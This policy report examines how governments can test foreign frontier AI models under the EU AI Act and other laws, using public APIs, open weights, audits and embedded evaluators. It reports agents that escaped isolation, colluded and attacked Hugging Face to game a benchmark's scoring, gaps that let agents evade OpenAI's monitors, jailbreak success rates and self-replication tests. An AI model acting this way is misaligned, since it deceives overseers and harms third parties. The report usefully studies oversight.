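Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories call on EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if needed, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check for itself what companies say about computing power and test results.

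### The staff behind the powers

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. If the 36 were divided among ten frontier developers, each developer would have fewer than four people assigned to it, and those people also have to read documents, hold the compliance dialogues and prepare legal decisions. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and no enforcement duties.

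Recruitment is part of the problem. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* cites reporting that senior posts in the AI Office were vacant in late 2025, that fixed pay scales made it hard to attract people from industry, and that candidates took other jobs during the months-long hiring process. The Office has since begun recruiting more staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser, who will support its testing.

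Outside experts could do much of the testing, but many of the people who know frontier models best have recently worked for a developer or been paid by one. The Commission would exclude many of them if it applied its independence rule strictly, but the developer would have grounds to challenge the result if the rule were applied loosely. For its first evaluation, the AI Office would probably do better to test one model for one danger, such as cyberattacks, than to attempt a complete inspection.

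A larger staff would not solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access is necessary, but that developers still largely decide what counts as "safe" and when they have tested enough. The EU safety teams that Hungary has proposed placing inside the companies would face the same difficulty. In capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This avoids understating a danger but may overstate it. If another developer chose differently, the two companies' scores would not be comparable. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a standard list of such choices and that each developer be required to explain its own. This would be cheaper than testing every model and would help the Office decide which to test, though a developer could still give a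 poor explanation.

### Whether the Act covers a model before release

The summer incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to them. The Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before its developer places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, also excludes models in "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On this reading, the AI Office has no right to inspect an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory and attacks a European hospital, though the developer may have broken other laws.

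The Act's exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent's accidental escape onto the internet fits this definition poorly, even if the agent attacks a real company, because the developers meant to keep it inside a closed environment.

The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was selling Sol in the EU at the time, the exclusion for pre-market research would be hard to apply to it. OpenAI would already have had to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and a test that ends in an attack on another company is evidence about how well it did so. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's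 thinking say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission can argue that the Act covers unreleased models because some duties start before launch. Developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the Act applied only after release. But a duty to notify does not automatically give the Commission a right to test. The Court of Justice has not ruled on any of this, and a developer facing a large fine would have good reason to ask it to.

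A limited release to a few European companies might be enough to put a model on the EU market, because the Act counts supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. However, Laura Caroli, who was involved in drafting the Act, told Politico in April that the EU had been sidelined over Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not released it on the market. The Decoder reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. Those guidelines could extend the Act to some models used only inside companies, but they are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the Court.

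### How a developer can stay out of reach: the case of DeepSeek

A developer can avoid inspection by not selling a model in Europe. If a foreign company refuses to cooperate or pay a fine, the most the Commission can do is bar its model from the EU market, which has no effect on a company that already stays out. Staying out means giving up European revenue, so the threat works best against developers with many paying customers there.

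The Commission cannot cut off the supply of an open-weight model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 as both an app and a file of weights. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS, counts investigations of DeepSeek in 13 jurisdictions and notes that anyone could still download the weights.

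CEPS concludes that the case shows how little the Act's rule on representatives means for open-weight models. Under this rule, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. But the rule did not apply until August 2025, and the Garante was enforcing data protection law. Even today the Act might not oblige DeepSeek to have a representative for R1. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes the text of Article 54, which exempts free and open-source models unless they present systemic risks. The Act, as adopted, presumes such risks when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, gives 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of training text. By a standard rule of thumb, each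 active weight needs about six calculations per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold, so R1's further training would have had to triple the total to cross it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it must justify doing so. Because R1 came out before August 2025, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act.

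A representative may not know much about the model. Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires it to keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, check that the developer has met its duties and answer the AI Office's requests. It doesn't have to hold the weights, the source code or records of internal tests. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This warns the Office, but leaves it without a contact in Europe when it has the most questions.

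The AI Office can inspect R1's weights without DeepSeek's help, but it cannot recall copies that others have made. CEPS proposes legal duties for platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. These duties might keep a dangerous model out of many businesses, which prefer convenient and lawful sources. They would do little against criminals because, as CEPS points out, the files also spread through mirrors and torrents (file-sharing between users).

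### South Korea, China and data protection orders

Other governments also use access to their markets to obtain information from foreign developers, but none of the laws below combines strong penalties with a broad right to examine a frontier model's dangerous abilities.

| Law | Foreign companies it reaches | What officials can demand | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that place a model on the EU market | Documents, and access up to the level that employees have | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; removal from the market |
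| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI companies serving Korea; larger ones need a representative there | Documents, and inspection of business premises after a suspected violation | 30 million won (about $20,000); orders to stop or correct a violation |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Companies offering services to the public in mainland China | Safety assessment and filing; explanations of training data and algorithms | Blocking of foreign services |
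| EU data protection law, as Italy applied it | Companies that handle the data of people in the EU | Information, audits, and access to premises and equipment | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million; a ban on processing data |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of several size thresholds, such as a million daily users in Korea or total annual sales of 1 trillion won. The representative submits the company's reports on safety measures, and Korean law treats certain violations by the representative as the company's own. The main threshold for the law's safety duties is 10²⁶ calculations in training, and GPT-6 Astra's estimated total is about nine times that. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which is 0.003% of turnover for a company with sales of 1 trillion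 won and a thousandth of the EU's percentage. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

South Korea used its privacy law to get more cooperation from DeepSeek than Italy did. In February 2025, after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there. It restored them in late April, after the regulator had published its findings and DeepSeek had changed its privacy policy. DeepSeek told Italy that European law did not apply to it, but it evidently wanted to keep its Korean users. The Korean regulator examined how the app handled personal data but did not examine what the model could help someone do.

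China controls entry to the market more tightly. Its 2023 rules require a safety assessment and a filing for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and officials can make a company explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, the company must check the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen test questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. Many of the questions are about political content that China prohibits. A regulator with other priorities could use the same procedure to check whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so Chinese officials cannot use the filing system to inspect them.

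At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. Four weeks later the company restored the service with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Data protection authorities can also audit companies and enter their premises, but only to check how they handle personal data. These powers usually wouldn't cover testing whether a model can design a cyberattack.

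### What a small market could copy

A small country would gain little by copying the EU's fines. If it accounts for 0.5% of a developer's worldwide sales, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would equal six years of the company's sales there, so the company would probably leave rather than pay. The government can credibly threaten only what the company would lose by leaving, which is the profit it expects from local customers plus any damage to its reputation elsewhere. If inspection costs more than that, the company will withhold the product.

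Inspection should therefore require little extra work from the developer. A country could require foreign developers to send it copies of the documentation and test summaries that they already prepare for the EU's AI Office, translated only where necessary. A developer would find it awkward to refuse after telling customers that it complies with European law. It may still object to showing business secrets to another government, so the country would need strict confidentiality rules and secure storage for the documents.

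South Korea's local representative rule is also worth copying, with more duties. The law could require the representative to keep a current list of the models on sale, the results of the main safety tests and a record of serious incidents, and to answer requests within a fixed number of days. Size thresholds would exempt small companies, which might otherwise leave the market over the cost of a representative. The government would still have to trust the developer's files, but a false statement to a local representative could give it grounds to act under domestic law.

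A government can also set conditions as a customer. Ministries, public hospitals and schools may together be one of the largest buyers in a small country, and their purchasing contracts can require a fixed version of the model, higher query limits and prompt notice of incidents. This requires no new regulator and no threat to block the product for everyone else. But a contract gives the government no rights over models it does not buy, such as one that foreign criminals use, and a small country's contract is unlikely to persuade a developer to hand over its weights.

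## Testing without the developer's help

A government can test many of a foreign developer's models even if it has no agreement with the developer and no law the developer must obey. It can pay to query models through the public API, like any other customer. It can also download open-weight models and run them on its own computers.

Testing can be cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the cost of running one long simulated cyberattack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten runs with the most expensive model would cost about $850. Countries that have no institute like AISI can therefore afford to use commercial APIs, and some African evaluators already do.

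### What a sample of answers can show

A tester usually sends a model a sample of prompts, counts the failures and uses the result to estimate how often the model fails in general. If a share p of n prompts fail, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 20 of 400 prompts, a failure rate of 5%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2.9% and 7.1%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

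If the model never fails, the formula gives a misleading margin of zero. The tester should instead find the highest failure rate, p, that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For 1,000 prompts, solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 0.3%. A model with a perfect score on 1,000 prompts could therefore fail 3,000 times in a million uses. That might be acceptable if the failures are clumsy translations, but not if they are instructions for making a weapon. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 by the same standard, the tester would need about 300,000 prompts without a failure.

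These calculations assume that the test prompts resemble real use. Attackers do not choose prompts at random, so they will succeed more often than a random sample suggests. The calculations also assume that the government is testing the same model the public gets, which it often cannot check.

### When an auditor gets different answers from the public

A company that expects an audit may show the auditor better behaviour than its customers see. Researchers call this fairwashing because they have mostly studied it in audits for discrimination. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) notes that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance, which gives a company time to prepare. It also cites two projects in which Meta worked with outside scientists. In one, the scientists received inconsistent data, and in the other, critics found that Facebook's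 recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Neither case proves that Meta meant to deceive anyone.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, gave an early proof that an outsider who receives a single explanation from an AI service cannot tell whether it is false, because the service can always invent an innocent rule that fits that one decision. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason. To expose the lie, an auditor needs two cases that differ only in the forbidden characteristic and receive different decisions. Such a pair always exists if the service discriminates, but in the worst case the auditor has to try every possible input to find it.

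In practice it may be easier. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to judge credit risk from the records of 1,000 German bank customers, then swapped sensitive details between customers. Swapping all four sensitive details changed 4.25% of the decisions, while swapping only sex and personal status changed 0.27%. To be 99% sure of finding a changed decision, an auditor would need about 106 pairs of queries in the first case and 1,700 in the second. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, but those numbers correspond to 99.9%.) A government could afford that many queries, but a provider can limit how many it accepts from one customer. A chatbot also accepts far more varied inputs than a credit model with 24 fields.

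If a company can change its model after an audit, carefully chosen questions may protect the auditor no better than random ones. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assumed that the changed model must still give the same answers to the auditor's questions. They proved that no way of choosing questions then protects the auditor better than picking them at random, provided the model makes yes-or-no decisions and is flexible enough to fit any set of answers. Retraining a large language model to keep 1,000 particular answers and change all the others would be difficult, but a company could get the same effect by storing those answers and returning them whenever someone asked the same questions.

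Auditors need to keep their questions secret. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues proved that a company can always pick answers that look both fair and honest if it knows which answers an auditor would find plausible. Secret questions with known correct answers make this deception riskier, because a company that alters its answers to look fair will get some of them visibly wrong.

The auditor also needs a second source of answers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) proved in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who relies only on the company's audit interface cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the required standard, however many queries the auditor sends. They propose comparing those answers with answers from a source the company does not control, such as what ordinary users see. During the 2024 European Parliament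 elections, for example, researchers compared TikTok's official API with its public interface and found significant discrepancies.

The two sources seldom correspond exactly. If the auditor matches them correctly with probability p, and the company has manipulated a share γ of its answers, the expected share of mismatches is:

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

In an experiment on census data, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. At that accuracy, 127 comparisons would produce about 7 mismatches if the company were honest and about 19 if it had manipulated 10% of its answers. In the experiment, 127 comparisons out of 750 queries were enough to detect manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor must use independent data to estimate how often matching errors occur, since a company that supplied the estimate could pass off its manipulation as such errors.

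An ordinary customer account can give a government a second source of evidence about a frontier model. A government that has tested a model under a voluntary agreement could later put the same private questions to the public version, using accounts that the developer cannot link to the government. If the public version fails much more often, the government has reason to ask why, though the explanation may be innocent, such as a filter that worked differently in the test version.

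The suspected manipulation that these researchers cite involves social media platforms, not frontier developers. But a model that recognises tests can produce the same mismatch without anyone at the company intending it, and a second account will not reveal the mismatch if the questions still look like a test.

### Which model is behind the API

An API can also return answers from a different model than the one the provider advertises. The provider saves money by using a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely. This risk is greatest when a government tests an open-weight model through a hosting company or a closed model through a reseller.

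Governments in some countries may have no official way to buy access. OpenAI's API, for example, is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers, which it calls shadow APIs, and found 17 of them used in 187 research papers. It also checked 24 models from three popular resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's replies to chosen questions with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

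On safety tests, the resellers' models sometimes scored lower for harmfulness than the official ones and sometimes almost twice as high. A government that tested through such a service could pass a dangerous model or fail a safe one. Zhang and colleagues tested only three resellers, however, and a fingerprint match does not prove which model answered.

Several groups have developed tests to detect substitution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares a sample of replies from the API with a sample from the real model. If both come from the same model, replies should resemble each other as much between the samples as within them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that this test did no better than chance when a provider used a quantised copy for a fifth of requests. The classifiers they trained to distinguish quantised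 models' text from the originals' were right only about half the time. Asking a model its name reveals at most which family it belongs to, and a hidden instruction can make it give a false name.

The newest of these tests does better. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

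Here the surprise of a reply is the sum of −log(probability) over its tokens, which are words or parts of words. Honest providers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, and these shift the scores of all replies together. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The auditor flags the provider if this count is higher than the real model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

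The researchers tried this on two open-weight models from Alibaba and Google, using almost 144,000 replies from commercial APIs. When a provider replaced 10% of replies, 200 requests costing less than $0.16 were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Among 26 apparently honest providers, the highest rate of false alarms was 6.9%. Under the same conditions, neither the earlier test by Gao and colleagues nor the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ever detected the substitution. Zhu, Ye and colleagues had designed their test to avoid query patterns that a provider could recognise.

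Even *API-TAIL* failed in one case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its own developer. With normal customer settings, the test detected none of the 10% substitutions, even with 400 requests. More importantly for governments, it requires the real model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

An outsider can sometimes check whether a closed model has changed since its audit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and tracks the probabilities the API reports. It could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method works only if the API reports probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's API did so in March 2025 but Anthropic's did not. An alert also shows only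 that something changed, so the government would have to repeat its audit to find out whether the change matters. The government would need the developer's cooperation, such as a cryptographic proof, to establish which closed model produced an answer.

### Government tests of open-weight models

A government that runs open weights on its own servers knows which model it is testing, and the developer cannot change or withdraw that copy. CAISI has examined Chinese models this way. It has published five reports on them since January 2025, according to an article on Just Security, a US website on national security.

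In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

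CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of June 2026 (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then wrote the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

| Model | Tester and date | Ability compared with closed US models | Safeguards or censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
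| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks | Heavy censorship in Chinese, little in other languages tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months behind overall | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Overall, similar to GPT-5.2, which is 6 months older | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but no tasks that involved writing working attacks |
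| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks | Occasional refusals by V4 Pro, which repeated attempts overcame |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Significantly below the best on cyber tasks | Did not prevent attempted attacks |

To express the gap in ability between a model and its American counterparts in months, CAISI gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then looks for an American model with a similar ability score and compares the two release dates.

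AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months for the gap between open and closed models comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it had fewer simulated networks to test on. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. For models from most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. It describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before abilities like those of the best closed models become available without the same safeguards.

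The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests how short that preparation time can be. Three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, although it reached only step 17 on average. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%, so the test does not show that Kimi K3 can attack reliably. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

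### What holding the weights added, and what critics objected to

American testers at CAISI ran the models themselves, which let them check Chinese companies' claims under conditions they controlled. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it eight months behind, using tests that included private ones. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, which makes it harder to argue that it picked ones DeepSeek would do badly on. Before relying on its set-up for testing GLM-5.2, CAISI also reproduced two scores the developer had published.

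A government can test a downloaded model in whatever language matters to it. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it answered in Chinese, but only 7% in English. A tester who runs the model without the company's filters can attribute such answers to the model itself.

However, these tests were largely black-box, even though the testers had white-box access to the models. The GLM-5.2 report lists no examination of the model's internal activity and no fine-tuning. CAISI did not remove the model's trained refusals either, although it warns that people who run open-weight models can do so. Its safeguard results therefore show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. CAISI tested the quantised version that the developer, Z.ai, appears to serve, but it did not query Z.ai's API and says the results there might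 differ.

Critics of the 2025 DeepSeek report objected mainly to its cost comparison, in which CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency website, published the objections. They were that the comparison used API prices, although users can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines, and that it left out newer DeepSeek models whose API prices were less than half as high. The criticism has some merit, since CAISI found in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But prices don't affect how easily someone can hijack a model.

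The choice of comparison also affects the safety results. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters, and the Chinese ones ran without any. This matches how people would use each kind of model, but part of the difference in results comes from the filters rather than the models.

Other governments also have reason for caution because the US government presented the results in political terms. In the press release on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". For every other country, foreign AI includes American AI. A third government that doubts CAISI's neutrality can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, though not the private ones.

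A government with only a public account would find it harder to repeat CAISI's comparison with closed models. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of American models without some of the safeguards that customers get, so that refusals would not lower their scores. Without access to those versions, the government would underestimate what the closed models can do and conclude that the open ones had almost caught up.

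### How testers can disagree about the same model

Chinese institutions have also tested American open-weight models, with contradictory results. According to Bello, a team at Fudan University concluded in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba could replicate themselves, which the team treated as a red line. Shanghai AI Laboratory later examined the same models and concluded that none had reached that line.

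Both could have reported their observations correctly. "Self-replication" might mean that a model starts a second copy of itself on a computer that already holds its weights, or that it breaks into another company's computer and runs there without help. The result also depends on the software tools the model can use, how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. In Kimi K3's simulated attacks, for example, a tester who requires only one success would conclude that the model can carry out the attack, while one who requires success in most attempts would conclude that it can't.

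Less obvious testing choices also affect scores. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. On a test of writing software attacks, the same model scored 21% in CAISI's own report and 24% in its joint report with AISI two weeks later. Differences of this size would not normally change a verdict, but they could if a model were close to a legal threshold.

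Governments could avoid some disputes by agreeing on the definition, the tools and the pass mark before they test. If they still disagree about a model with open weights, a third institute can run both tests on exactly the same version. The developer of a closed model may replace the disputed version before anyone can settle the question.

### What remains out of reach

Testing through public channels cannot begin until the model is released. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after that model's release, and its first report on DeepSeek eight months after the release of R1. A developer can repair or withdraw a closed model after a bad result, but it cannot recall open weights that people have downloaded.

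Kimi K3 was a partial exception because its developer, Moonshot AI, offered the model online 11 days before the planned release of its weights. AISI and CAISI published preliminary results four days before that planned date. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and neither had the power to delay the release. A government with that power could benefit from such a gap, and could ask developers to extend it to several weeks.

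The developer's terms of service may forbid testers who buy access from trying to get round safeguards. Testers cannot measure how well the safeguards work without breaking such a rule, and if they break it, the developer may close their account before they finish. A government can protect its testers from prosecution at home, but it would need the developer's written permission to be sure of keeping access.

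The most capable models are closed, and some, such as Mythos 5.1 and the models that companies have not released, are not available to the public at all. A government without its own access to these models depends on reports from the developer or from someone the developer has given access.

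## Independent auditors and evaluators placed inside companies

A government that cannot inspect a foreign model can rely on someone who has. Investors who never see a company's books rely on an auditor who reads them in confidence and publishes an opinion. A private auditor could similarly examine a developer's models and internal records, then publish conclusions for any government to use. The government would need good reasons to trust the auditor.

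### A plan for private audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an industry of private auditors, some commercial and some non-profit, to check what frontier developers claim about safety and security. The auditors would also compare each developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Under the plan, a system counts as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, so the audits would probably cover open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI estimated to be about eight months behind.

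The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only employees use, protection against theft, and how managers decide whether a model is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would interview staff and study model internals, training processes and records of how the company divides its computing power. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

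An auditor with that much access could check things that AISI cannot learn by testing a model, such as how much of a company's research is now done by AI.

The more an auditor has to rely on the company's unverified claims, the less a reader can conclude from the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude | Recommended use |
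|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, as in the best current assessments | Mainly how a particular system behaves, if the company's information is right | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | How well the company manages its risks, with some trust in the company still necessary | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
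| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible; research and trials |
| AAL-4 | Checks thoroughly enough to expose deception by the company | That the company has not seriously deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible; research and trials |

At the levels possible today, an auditor cannot rule out that the company has deceived it. An AAL-1 report is still useful if the company is honest but careless, because the auditor may notice faults the company missed. The report gives a foreign government much less protection against a company that hides a bad result.

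Audit reports also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to expire automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds, for example because the developer has changed the model. A ministry that relied on an audit when it bought a model would then know when to ask for a new audit.

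Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. Their experience makes the plan more practical, but their employers could benefit if governments adopted it.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let outsiders investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved. The attack did not trigger California's law on reporting AI incidents. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and only when the model's behaviour occurs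 outside an evaluation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of an investigation at OpenAI. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six. One of the seven agreed questions came from OpenAI. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

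METR had recently published a list of what a thorough investigation needs, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI allowed only part of what was on the list.

| What METR said investigators need | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research prototype behind about 95% of the agents |
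| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the prototype either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

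Even so, the investigators learned that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and many of its tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could cheat.

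The investigators attributed about 5% of the agents to Sol, the released model, for which the European Commission has a stronger legal case. Without the outside report, the Commission would have had to rely solely on OpenAI's account of how much Sol was involved.

The report covers only part of the incident. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. It also did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or its plans to prevent a repeat. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's separate report, so a government should not treat either report as confirmation of the other.

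The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so agents running on Sol did most of the analysis. METR found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One failed to make clear that an attacking agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and although METR saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, METR could not rule this out. An auditor in this position should repeat some of the analysis with another developer's model, preferably an open-weight model that the auditor runs itself.

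OpenAI could redact the report, but not a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This helps readers abroad, who cannot see what is missing. But METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

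One commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but refused to call the report independent, because their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American air accidents. That would require a law, and METR's admission is a good argument for one, because investigators with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back.

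METR had more time for another inspection, which it described in October 2026 in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access to the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several gaps that could let an agent avoid monitoring. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it has since extended its monitoring.

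### Evaluators who stay inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his company's commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that also called for slower progress in AI capabilities. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators will have permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices.

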